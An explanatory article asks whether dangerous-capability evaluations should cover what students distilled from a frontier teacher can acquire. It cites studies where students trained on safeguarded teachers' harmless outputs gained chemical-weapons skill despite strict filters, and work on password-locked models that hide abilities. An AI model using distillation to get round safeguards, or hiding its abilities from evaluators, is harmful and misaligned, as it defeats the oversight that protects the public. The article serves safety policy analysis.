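# Should Dangerous Capability Evaluations Cover What a Teacher Model Can Pass to Students?

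## What do dangerous capability evaluations test, and how does one model teach another?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could substantially help someone cause severe harm, for instance by guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. Companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, run these tests during training and before release, and use the results to decide what protections a model needs. These companies and many others also train new models on the outputs of existing ones, which is called distillation. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model.

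An evaluation tests the model that a company is about to release. A student is a different model, which may belong to someone else and may not exist until months after the test.

### What the evaluations measure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among the industry body's member companies, covers three main domains. Evaluators test whether a model can help people develop and deliver chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, whether it can automate sophisticated cyberattacks, and whether it can do AI research on its own. They test AI research because a model that matches human experts could speed up the development of more capable models. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found a similar focus, with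 biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research the threats covered most often.

The tests differ considerably in cost and in what they can prove. The cheapest kind compares a new model with an older one on standard question sets. If the new model consistently scores lower in biology than a model already judged safe to release, the developer can usually stop there. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can help someone overcome one particular obstacle. For example, if experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops most novices from making a biological weapon, evaluators test whether the model can supply that skill. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless substitute for a large part of the full task, some with the model and some without it, and evaluators measure how much the model raises the success rate.

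A developer compares the evaluation result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has committed to stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy CBRN weapons. The comparison takes judgement because a test score doesn't directly show what people could do with the model in the real world. Developers often compare novices using the model with human experts. If the novices still perform well below expert level on the key tasks, developers conclude that lack of expertise remains an obstacle. Many also add a safety margin. If a model reaches the threshold, some company policies prescribe particular safeguards, and others require a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

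Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities, such as trained refusals, output filters, and checks on who holds an account. They also interfere with testing, because a model that refuses every question about pathogens will score badly however much it knows. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already has through prompting, tools or light training. Many keep a "low-refusal" version of the model for testing only, and some train that version further on the skill in question. Even this may not bring out everything the model can do, and OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people will later get out of the model.

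A low-refusal test measures what a model can do, not what it will do for an ordinary customer with its safeguards on. Developers test the safeguards separately, by attacking them. A model can score high on the low-refusal test and still give a customer almost nothing dangerous.

Neither test measures what somebody can build from the model's outputs. That depends on the teacher, how capable the student was to begin with, how many outputs its trainer collects, and how much computing power the trainer has. A teacher might refuse all questions about weapons while answering a hundred thousand questions about ordinary chemistry. Testing the teacher alone, with or without its refusals, will not show whether a student trained on those answers comes any closer to a dangerous skill. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a related weakness in bottleneck assessments, which usually examine one model in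 isolation and so can miss what an adversary might achieve by combining two models with complementary strengths. Distillation is one way to combine them.

### Learning from probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed training a small model to match a large model's probabilities as well as the correct answers. For language models this is logit distillation, and the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) at a single token can be written

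$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log p_S(y) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2 \sum_{v \in V} p_T(v;\tau)\,\log\frac{p_T(v;\tau)}{p_S(v;\tau)}$$

$y$ is the token that actually came next in the training text, and $p_S(y)$ is the probability the student gave it. The cross-entropy on the true label, $-\log p_S(y)$, is small when that probability is high. The sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student's distribution $p_S$ from the teacher's distribution $p_T$, which is zero only when the two are identical. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the true text and the teacher's distribution.

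The symbol $\tau$ is the temperature. Both models divide their logits by it before converting them to probabilities:

$$p(v;\tau) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{u \in V}\exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $p_S(y)$ without a temperature means $\tau = 1$. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so that unlikely tokens count for more. It also weakens the training signal from the teacher by a factor of about $1/\tau^2$, and the $\tau^2$ in the loss makes up for this. (Hinton and colleagues wrote the teacher's term as a cross-entropy. The two versions differ only by a quantity that does not depend on the student, so they train it identically.)

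Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a low weight on the true labels. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports similar results for language models. The student's performance barely changed as long as the teacher's term had more than half the weight, and giving the true text more weight helped only when the teacher was particularly weak.

The teacher's probabilities are useful to a student even though the teacher's most likely word is usually right. For example, suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

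| Next token | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sydney | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Vienna | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

If the trainer samples one word from the teacher, it will most likely be "Canberra". Both students gave that word a probability of 0.80, so both get the same loss of $-\log 0.80$, about 0.22. But student B gives Vienna a much higher probability than Sydney of being the capital of Australia. At a temperature of 1, the divergence from the teacher's full distribution is about 0.04 for student A and 0.15 for student B, so training on the probabilities corrects B's mistake at once. A trainer with only sampled words would have to ask the same question many times before "Sydney" appeared often enough to correct it. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the teacher's probability for Sydney from 0.07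 to 0.18, which makes the correction stronger.

These small probabilities can carry a surprising amount of information. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a handwritten 3 from the data used to train the student on its teacher's outputs. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly, and 98.6 per cent of them after the researchers adjusted a single parameter that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

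Zhao and Zhu (2023) prove how large the advantage is in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*. If a student has $|S|$ possible inputs, $|A|$ possible labels and $n$ examples from the teacher, the best achievable error with labels alone shrinks like $\sqrt{|S||A|/n}$. If the student also gets the teacher's probability for each sampled label, the rate improves to $|S||A|/n$. With the teacher's full distribution over labels, it is $|S|/n$, which doesn't depend on the number of possible labels. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many examples with labels alone, but only ten times as many with full distributions. A language model has far too many possible inputs for these rates to forecast its error, but richer information from the teacher plausibly still helps it learn from fewer examples.

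### Learning from text

Most outsiders never see a frontier model's full probabilities. They can still use sequence distillation, in which the student trains on text that the teacher wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_S(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ is the teacher's response of $n$ tokens, $\hat{y}_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is the sequence of response tokens before it. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model on text, except that the teacher wrote the text instead of a human, so anyone who can fine-tune a model can use it.

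Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed the method as a shortcut. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible sentences, but nobody can compute these, so they trained it on one high-probability sentence for each input. In German–English translation, that sentence held on average 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability. Their students still did better on English–German translation than students trained on word-by-word probabilities, and about as well on Thai–English. So withholding probabilities makes each example less informative, but it does not necessarily make distillation fail.

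Several other approaches use the same loss on richer text. In one, the student trains on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer, so that it practises the method as well as the result. Synthetic data, the broadest category, is any training data written by a model, including invented exercises, explanations and worked examples.

When models act as agents, using tools over many steps, a student can learn from trajectories, which record the teacher's actions and their results. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, give the example of a coding agent that must repair a program after a software library changes. The agent makes a sweeping edit, finds that it has broken something else, undoes it, makes a smaller edit and runs all the tests. In training, the student learns to predict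 the teacher's actions, while the test results and error messages serve only as context. The failed edit is worth keeping in the data because successful edits alone would not teach the student how to recover from mistakes. Luo and colleagues also use "distillation" to describe storing a teacher's know-how in reusable scripts or workflows, which can improve a student agent without changing its parameters.

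### Learning from the teacher's judgement

A teacher can also score answers that the student writes, and reinforcement learning then makes the highly scored answers more likely. The training data need not include any text written by the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes variants in which the student's trainer derives a marking scheme from the differences between the teacher's answers and the student's, and rewards the student for meeting each criterion.

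If the teacher's probabilities are available, the trainer can score every token in a response the student writes. The score is $\log (p_T/p_S)$, which is positive if the teacher gave the token a higher probability than the student did. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative scores. This is one form of on-policy distillation, and it gives the student feedback on its own mistakes. A student trained only on the teacher's correct solutions gets no guidance on how to continue after a wrong step, so its errors can compound. In the worst case, an error of size $\epsilon$ at each step leads to a total error on the order of $\epsilon n^2$ over $n$ steps.

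### Who can use which route

How one model can teach another depends mostly on the access someone has to the teacher. A developer distilling its own model has full access, including to the model's internal activations. An API customer, whose programs send prompts to a model on the developer's computers, receives only what the developer chooses to return. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can obtain, run and retrain, has nearly the same technical access as the developer. The table shows what is technically possible, which may be more than the developer's terms allow.

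| Route | Developer | API customer | Downloader of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit distillation | Yes | Rarely, since it needs the full probabilities | Yes |
| Sequence distillation and other synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning traces | Yes | Only the part that the developer shows | Yes |
| Agent trajectories | Yes | Yes, usually without the full reasoning between actions | Yes |
| Teacher as grader | Yes | Yes, through written scores and critiques | Yes, including token by token |

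Someone who downloads an open-weight model may not need to train a student on its outputs. Retraining the model itself until it stops refusing is often simpler, and evaluators can anticipate this by doing the same in their tests. Distillation matters most when a developer keeps the weights private but sells the model's outputs.

Most distillation is ordinary and authorised. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (February 2026) defines authorised distillation as distillation within a company or under a permissive licence. Companies use distillation to make models that are cheaper, faster or small enough to run on a phone. It is also a standard stage in making large models. According to *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, three Chinese model families, used on-policy distillation.

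Adversarial distillation means training a student on a teacher model's outputs against the terms of the teacher's developer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines it as systematic and unauthorised, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns on an industrial scale. It differs from ordinary distillation in lacking the developer's permission. Both use the same loss functions and many of the same prompts, which is why the Frontier Model Forum considers adversarial distillation hard to detect.

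The Forum's main safety worry is that a student may acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. In its brief, the Forum warns that distilled coding models keep strong skills while learning little or none of the teacher's safety training. The brief presents no measurements for this, and the Forum's members have a commercial interest in stopping people from copying their models. The mechanism is still plausible, because account checks and output filters run on the developer's computers and are not passed on through the teacher's text. A student learns directly from the teacher's refusals only if the person collecting the data provokes some and leaves them in. A company that distils its own model could lose safeguards in the same way, but it can give the student safety training and test it before release.

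### What should the test cover?

If a teacher falls below every threshold even with its refusals removed and its abilities well elicited, a student that imitates it will usually be no more dangerous. The existing evaluation therefore already covers most of what the teacher could pass on. Song and Zheng cite exceptions in which students outscored their teachers, including some students trained by several teachers at once.

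The harder case is a teacher that crosses a threshold but is still sold because its safeguards keep the risk low. Those safeguards restrict the teacher's responses to customers, but they don't restrict a student that a customer trains.

Should developers test only the teacher, fully eliciting its abilities and checking its safeguards, or should they also test what it can teach? The wider test would train student models as a realistic outsider could, using outputs the release makes available, and compare their dangerous abilities with those of the same models trained without those outputs.

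## How much of a teacher's ability can a student acquire?

A student's final score doesn't show how much it learned from its teacher, because the student may have been good at the task already. A better measure is the gap recovered, the share of the difference between the untrained student and the teacher that training closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student after training} - \text{student before training}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before training}}$$

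Suppose a teacher solves 80 per cent of a set of problems and a student solves 20 per cent. After training on the teacher's solutions, the student solves 65 per cent. It has recovered 45 points of a 60-point gap, or 75 per cent. If the student had started at 60 per cent, the same final score would recover 5 points of a 20-point gap, or 25 per cent.

The ratio can vary widely between the skills of a single student. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) calculated it for a small model that had learned to summarise text, and found values from 12 per cent for faithfulness to the source to 92 per cent for length. The ratio becomes unstable when the teacher and the untrained student have similar scores, and it can exceed 100 per cent because a student can outperform its teacher. It is also a poor guide to danger without the raw scores, because capability thresholds concern a model's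 absolute level of capability. A student that recovers half the gap to a very strong teacher may be more capable than one that recovers nearly all the gap to a weak teacher.

Most evidence on transfer comes from mathematics, code and general knowledge, where answers are easy to check. Fewer experiments cover chemistry and cyberattacks.

### A formula for the student's loss

*Distillation Scaling Laws* offers a way to predict how good a student will be before anyone trains it. The researchers trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on English web text, using logit distillation. They measured each model's cross-entropy loss on text it had not seen (lower is better). Their formula for the student's loss $L_S$ is

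$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens in its distillation data. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would have reached by training on $D_S$ tokens of ordinary text without a teacher. The remaining letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

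Everything after the first $L_T$ measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets more parameters and more data, so a student with unlimited amounts of both would match the teacher. The teacher's size and training data don't appear in the formula, because they affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

The formula also allows for a capacity gap, which means that beyond some point a better teacher produces a worse student. Lowering $L_T$ reduces the first term but increases the shortfall, because a stronger teacher's predictions are harder for a small student to reproduce. As an invented example, suppose a student falls 0.2 short of a teacher whose loss is 2.5, 0.3 short of one at 2.3, and 0.6 short of one at 2.1. The student's loss will be 2.7, 2.6 and 2.7, so it does best with the middle teacher. The turning point depends on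 the ratio of $L_T$ to $\tilde{L}_S$, so a larger student, or one with more data, can benefit from a stronger teacher.

The formula fitted the experiments to within about 1 per cent, even when the researchers extrapolated from weaker models to stronger ones. It implies that someone with a small student and little data may gain nothing by copying the best available model. The same experiments showed that ordinary training catches up with distillation given enough data and computing power. Distillation saves resources mainly when a good teacher already exists, as it does for anyone who can buy access to a frontier model.

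But the formula predicts only the average loss on web text, and a student could improve greatly at a rare skill while that average barely changes. The students were also trained from scratch on the teacher's full probabilities, whereas an outsider would usually fine-tune a capable existing model on text. And because the shortfall is always positive, the formula never predicts that a student will outperform its teacher, although some students in the experiments did.

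A single equation may not fit every ability. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026), the effect of distillation on mathematics and code depended on how many times the student went over the same data. For question answering, the best equation included both the total amount of training and the amount of distinct data.

### Is the strongest teacher the best one?

Studies that measure accuracy on tasks also find a capacity gap, but usually a modest one. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) paired five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model as teacher and student, in all 25 combinations. They improved the teachers' mathematics with reinforcement learning, then had each teacher score the student's own attempts token by token. The smallest student, with 0.5 billion parameters, reached 40.8 per cent accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter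 teacher but 37.7 per cent with a 14-billion-parameter one. The largest student kept improving with stronger teachers, from 77.7 to 87.3 per cent.

They fitted a formula for $G$, the student's best accuracy as a fraction of 1:

$$1 - G = 0.97\, N_S^{-0.30}\, N_T^{0.27}\, (1-G_T)^{0.95}$$

$N_S$ and $N_T$ are the sizes of the student and teacher in billions of parameters, and $G_T$ is the teacher's accuracy. If the teacher is larger than the student, the formula uses the size and accuracy of a teacher as large as the student. The exponent of 0.95 means the student's error rate is almost proportional to the teacher's. With the same teacher, a student twice as large makes about 19 per cent fewer errors. The positive exponent on $N_T$ means that if two teachers have the same accuracy, a student of the smaller one makes fewer errors. When Bao and colleagues left the largest models out of the fit,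 the formula still predicted those models' results to within about one percentage point.

Students as large as their teachers came within half a point of the accuracy their teachers had reached through reinforcement learning, closing nearly the whole gap. Students larger than their teachers always overtook them. A small specialist can therefore improve a model that is already more capable than it is, and the teacher's own score would understate the student's resulting ability. However, these results come from single runs within one model family, and the method needs token probabilities that API customers rarely get.

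The evidence for a capacity gap is weaker when students learn from written reasoning. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran experiments in which small students had seemed to learn better from weaker teachers. The original studies had compared students only after training. Kajitsuka and colleagues also included scores from before training and found that distillation had made most of the students worse at mathematics, so comparing only their final scores mostly shows which teacher harmed them less.

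They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers far outscored students, and distillation now usually helped. Comparisons between a large and a small teacher showed signs of a capacity gap in eight of the eleven tasks where training worked. Comparisons between teachers that wrote long and short reasoning showed such signs in two of ten. When one teacher was much better at the task than the other, its students did as well as the other's or better, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more correct examples.

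A trainer with access to the teacher's weights can also adapt the teacher to the student. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) reports that a simple attempt destroyed the teacher's reasoning ability, but a version using reinforcement learning produced better students. An API customer cannot retrain the teacher but could ask it for shorter or simpler explanations.

### From style to reasoning

In 2023, the evidence suggested that outsiders could copy little of a proprietary model's ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the best students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the students did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. They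 had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often false. Starting from a larger model improved the students' performance, but adding more imitation data did not.

In a narrower experiment from the same study, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers similar to those in one benchmark. Students trained on these examples improved greatly on that benchmark and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. So the study's negative result applied to broad imitation from a general mixture of conversations.

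Reasoning traces changed how much of a teacher's ability students could acquire in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, to reason (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It then fine-tuned much smaller open models on R1's outputs. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) reports that, according to the model card, the training set held about 800,000 curated examples. The table compares R1 with a 32-billion-parameter student on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The last column gives the student's averages over more than twenty repeat runs in *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025).

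| Test | R1, per cent | Student, DeepSeek's figures | Student, repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | about 71 |
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 94.3 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 62.1 | about 67 |

A student with about a twentieth of its teacher's parameters came within ten points of it on all three tests. DeepSeek also found that distillation gave a model of this size better results than direct reinforcement learning. However, single runs of the student on AIME 2024 ranged from 60 to 80 per cent, so an estimate of the gap recovered could be badly wrong if it is based on one run.

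The student's size still matters. On the 2025 competition, the 32-billion-parameter student averaged about 56 per cent in the repeat runs, while *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) measured an 8-billion-parameter student of R1 at about 34 per cent.

These results are consistent with the 2023 study, in which Gudibande and colleagues found that better base models and focused data helped. DeepSeek started from much stronger base models and concentrated on subjects where correct answers are easy to select. Each example also showed how to reach the answer.

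Traces from current commercial models can teach small students too, but the benefit can look much smaller when the comparison is with a student trained on answers alone rather than with the original student. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on traces from three such models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 0.8 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, while training on questions and answers without reasoning raised it to only 3.4 per cent. On MATH, a harder set, the student's score rose from 1.0 per cent to 11.3 per cent with answers alone and to between 12.1 and 16.3 per cent with traces.

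Suppose the teacher behind that 16.3 scores 95 per cent on MATH. The student would then have closed 16 per cent of the gap between its untrained score and the teacher's, but only 6 per cent of the gap that remained after training on answers alone. The second figure is closer to what the teacher's reasoning contributed. Summaries of the reasoning also helped the student, though less than full traces, so a developer that shows customers only summaries still passes on some of the benefit.

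### How much comes from the teacher?

Some of what looks like transfer would happen without a teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, tested this with more than 4,000 models. They kept the usual distillation loss, including the correct labels, but for some students replaced the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which gives every answer the same probability. This target contains no information about the task, but it discourages overconfidence, which can itself improve accuracy.

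These random controls often matched or beat real distillation. In one image-recognition experiment, the best distilled students reached 64.4 per cent accuracy and the best controls 65.7 per cent. But real distillation did better on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, where it reached 70.3 per cent and the controls 68.4 per cent. It also did slightly better in the language experiments.

When students did become more like their teachers, they copied mistakes disproportionately. In a small language model, distillation raised agreement with the teacher by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by only about 2 points where it was right. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute this to the loss function, which pushes the student towards any wrong answer that the teacher gives substantial probability. Models trained without the teacher already agree with it on many of the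 answers it gets right, so agreement has less room to rise there. This may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference.

They also trained a teacher to write "tha" instead of "the". Students that relied heavily on its probabilities wrote "tha" about 436 times in the test, compared with 106 for models trained independently.

The experiments used standard image and audio networks (ResNet, VGG and transformer types) and two tiny language models that predicted Shakespeare one character at a time, not modern large language models. The students also had the correct labels throughout, so a teacher could add little. But a student learning to reason from a frontier model's traces may have no other source of worked solutions. The findings are a good reason to include a control group in any transfer experiment, but they don't show that large language models learn little from their teachers.

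*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) makes a similar comparison with language models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, focusing on problems that the student never solved before training but the teacher sometimes did. The smallest student solved 42 or 51 per cent of these problems after distillation, depending on the method, and 41 per cent after reinforcement learning without a teacher. For the largest student, the figures were 71, 72 and 68 per cent. The students could therefore have gained most of this apparently new ability without the teacher. However, reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to check answers, which *DeepSeek-R1* notes is hard to build for tasks such as writing, so a teacher may be harder to replace in those areas.

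A student also does not always have the capacity to learn from traces. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), students the same size as the teacher (0.68 million parameters) never matched its accuracy by training on its traces, no matter how the researchers varied the data and the length of training. Students that started from an existing model barely improved on that model.

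### Teaching and eliciting

Training can improve a student by giving it a new ability (teaching) or by bringing out one it already had (eliciting). Both can produce the same scores before and after training. For example, Llama-3.2-3B's score of 0.8 per cent on school mathematics might mean that it couldn't do the arithmetic or that it didn't format its answers as the test required.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to elicit the hidden ability without using the password.

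On mathematics and coding tasks, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in others, even when each area had its own password. Locked models trained on a weaker model's demonstrations outperformed that model but did not regain their full ability.

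An ability hidden by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to recover. In a toy task, models trained from the start to hide an ability needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover it as models fine-tuned to hide it later. Abilities that nobody has deliberately trained may be even harder to bring out.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to tell teaching from eliciting by how much information the student absorbs. Their measure, excess description length, is

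$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_{i-1}(x_i,y_i) - L_{\text{test}}\right]$$

Here $\ell_{i-1}(x_i,y_i)$ is the student's loss on training example $i$ just before it learns from that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the fully trained student's average loss on new examples. The sum adds up how much worse the student predicted each example than it would after training.

Suppose two students both start with a loss of 3 bits per answer and finish at 1 bit. One gets there after 10 examples, so it absorbs at most 20 bits. The other improves steadily over 10,000 examples, with its loss averaging 1 bit above the final level, so it absorbs about 10,000 bits. The totals suggest that the first student already had the ability, while the second had to learn it. Donoway and colleagues develop this measure with mathematical proofs and toy models. It gives no fixed number of bits at which eliciting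 an ability becomes teaching it.

A teacher matters less if the student already has the ability. A few good demonstrations from almost any source may then bring it out, so withholding one teacher's outputs would achieve little. Testing the student with thorough elicitation should reveal such an ability before any distillation. If the student lacks the ability, its trainer needs far more data, and a teacher that can produce good examples cheaply matters much more.

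### Facts and skills

Facts and skills should transfer differently because facts are often independent of one another. Suppose a student must learn which code a medical database uses for a disease, and 16,384 codes seem equally likely. Identifying the right one takes $\log_2 16{,}384 = 14$ bits. A thousand unrelated codes take 14,000 bits, and learning the first 999 doesn't help with the last, so the trainer has to obtain every one from the teacher.

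A student that already partly knows a fact needs less information to learn it. If it has narrowed the choice to 16 codes, 4 bits are enough to identify the right one. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) is consistent with this. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on the identifiers that a medical database gives to symptoms and other features of disease. The best predictor of how quickly the model learned a feature's identifier was whether it already had some hidden knowledge of it. The researchers tentatively suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a weak association instead of creating a new one.

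This may also explain the narrow success in the 2023 imitation study. Its 6,000 training questions are unlikely to have contained most of the benchmark's answers, so the students probably learned, at least in part, to retrieve facts from their original training.

Some skills, such as solving equations, use the same steps on many problems. A student that learns the steps from some examples can use them on problems it has never seen, so it doesn't need more examples to solve more problems. Reasoning traces are well suited to teaching these skills because they show the steps. The student must still be large enough to carry out the steps, and it must already have the simpler skills they depend on.

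Most expert work requires both a method of reasoning and factual knowledge. A doctor diagnosing a rare disease, for example, needs a method for weighing symptoms and many specific facts about diseases. A few thousand worked diagnoses from a strong teacher might give a student the method but leave large gaps in its knowledge, and the student could then reason fluently from facts it had made up.

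## Has hazardous skill been shown to pass from teacher to student?

Hazardous skill has been shown to pass from teacher to student in chemistry and cybersecurity, though the evidence comes mainly from two experiments. In both, students were trained on a teacher's harmless or defensive work and then tested for dangerous skills. Neither experiment measured how much more harm a person could do with a student's help.

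### Harmless answers, hazardous chemistry

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone could combine the strengths of two models. A safeguarded frontier model has extensive scientific knowledge but refuses to apply it to weapons. An open-weight model with its refusals removed will attempt any task but has less knowledge. The researchers trained open-weight models on a frontier model's answers to harmless scientific questions, then tested them on eight tasks about chemical weapons. They screened the training data for dangerous substances so that any improvement would have to come from harmless material.

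The four students had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, and none would refuse a request. The main teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Recovering 100% of the gap meant performing as well as that same model with its refusals bypassed.

The students' answers were hard to score because a single wrong detail can ruin a chemical procedure. Kaunismaa and colleagues used two automatic measures. One counts how many technical keywords from strong models' answers also appear in the student's answer. The other, called an anchored comparison, has a judge model compare the student's answer with reference answers on each main part of the task and score accuracy, detail and coherence.

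To check these measures, the researchers asked chemical weapons experts which answer in each of 120 pairs would be more useful to an attacker. The anchored comparison agreed with the experts 88 per cent of the time. The keyword count agreed with them 75 per cent of the time, barely better than the 72 per cent achieved by choosing the longer answer.

The anchored comparison also detected more errors. When the researchers planted realistic mistakes in good answers, the anchored score fell for 51 per cent of the mistakes, while the keyword count fell for 10.5 per cent. They also scored published, expert-vetted procedures for harmless chemistry. These scored higher than Claude's answers on the anchored comparison and far lower on the keyword count. The anchored results therefore deserve more weight, but the anchored comparison still missed about half the planted mistakes, so it can overrate an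 answer that would fail in practice.

The best student recovered 38.8 per cent of the gap on the anchored comparison, and the weakest recovered 24.7 per cent. The paper's summary figure of about 40 per cent is therefore the best of four results, not an average. The same best student recovered 61.5 per cent on the keyword count.

Two controls suggest that the improvement depended on the teacher. Students improved little or got worse when trained on open chemistry textbooks or on answers written by an open-weight model. Each control used roughly as much text as the main experiment. The researchers also kept the answers to similar lengths, because longer answers score higher on both measures.

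Stronger teachers produced more capable students. When Kaunismaa and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher with successively newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the same student, Llama 3.3 70B, did better with each release. The table shows how much of the gap the student recovered on the anchored comparison, always measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whichever model was the teacher.

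| Teacher and training data | Gap recovered, per cent |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, harmless answers (main experiment) | 38.8 |
| Claude 4 Opus, harmless answers | 71.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, harmless answers on the most closely related subject | 33.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answers about biology | 16.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answers about chemical weapons | 50.9 |

The last three rows come from separate experiments with different questions, so they are best compared with one another.

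With Claude 4 Opus as its teacher, the student closed most of the gap to a model that had been among the best in the world less than a year earlier. On one task it overtook that model, improving by about 180 per cent of the original gap. More data also helped, but on some tasks the student stopped improving after 500 examples, while on others it was still improving at 10,000.

All these models are now old. A current teacher and open-weight student would both be much more capable to begin with, so the percentages are not estimates for models available in late 2026.

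The teacher's safeguards withheld the harmful answers, which cut the student's gain by about a third. The student recovered 50.9 per cent of the gap after training on answers about chemical weapons and 33.7 per cent after training on answers about the most closely related harmless subject. However, the newer teacher's harmless answers produced a larger gain than the older teacher's harmful ones.

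Kaunismaa and colleagues also tried an experimental system with a filter so strict that it refused nearly all of their original harmless questions, but they still collected about 4,000 harmless answers from it. The filter gave almost no protection against the transfer, since a student trained on these answers recovered 49 per cent of the gap, compared with 47 per cent for a student trained by an unfiltered teacher.

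### Knowledge, elicitation or style?

The student might have scored higher because it learned new chemistry, because training brought out chemistry it already had, or because it learned to write in a way that the judge model rewards.

The students' gains might come from copying the teacher's style, since students in Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 study learned to sound like ChatGPT without becoming more accurate. To test this, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained students on answers about other subjects, with similar length and formatting. Training on biology answers recovered half as much of the gap as training on answers about the most closely related subject, and some other subjects recovered even less. General style therefore can't explain the whole gain, though it may explain some of it.

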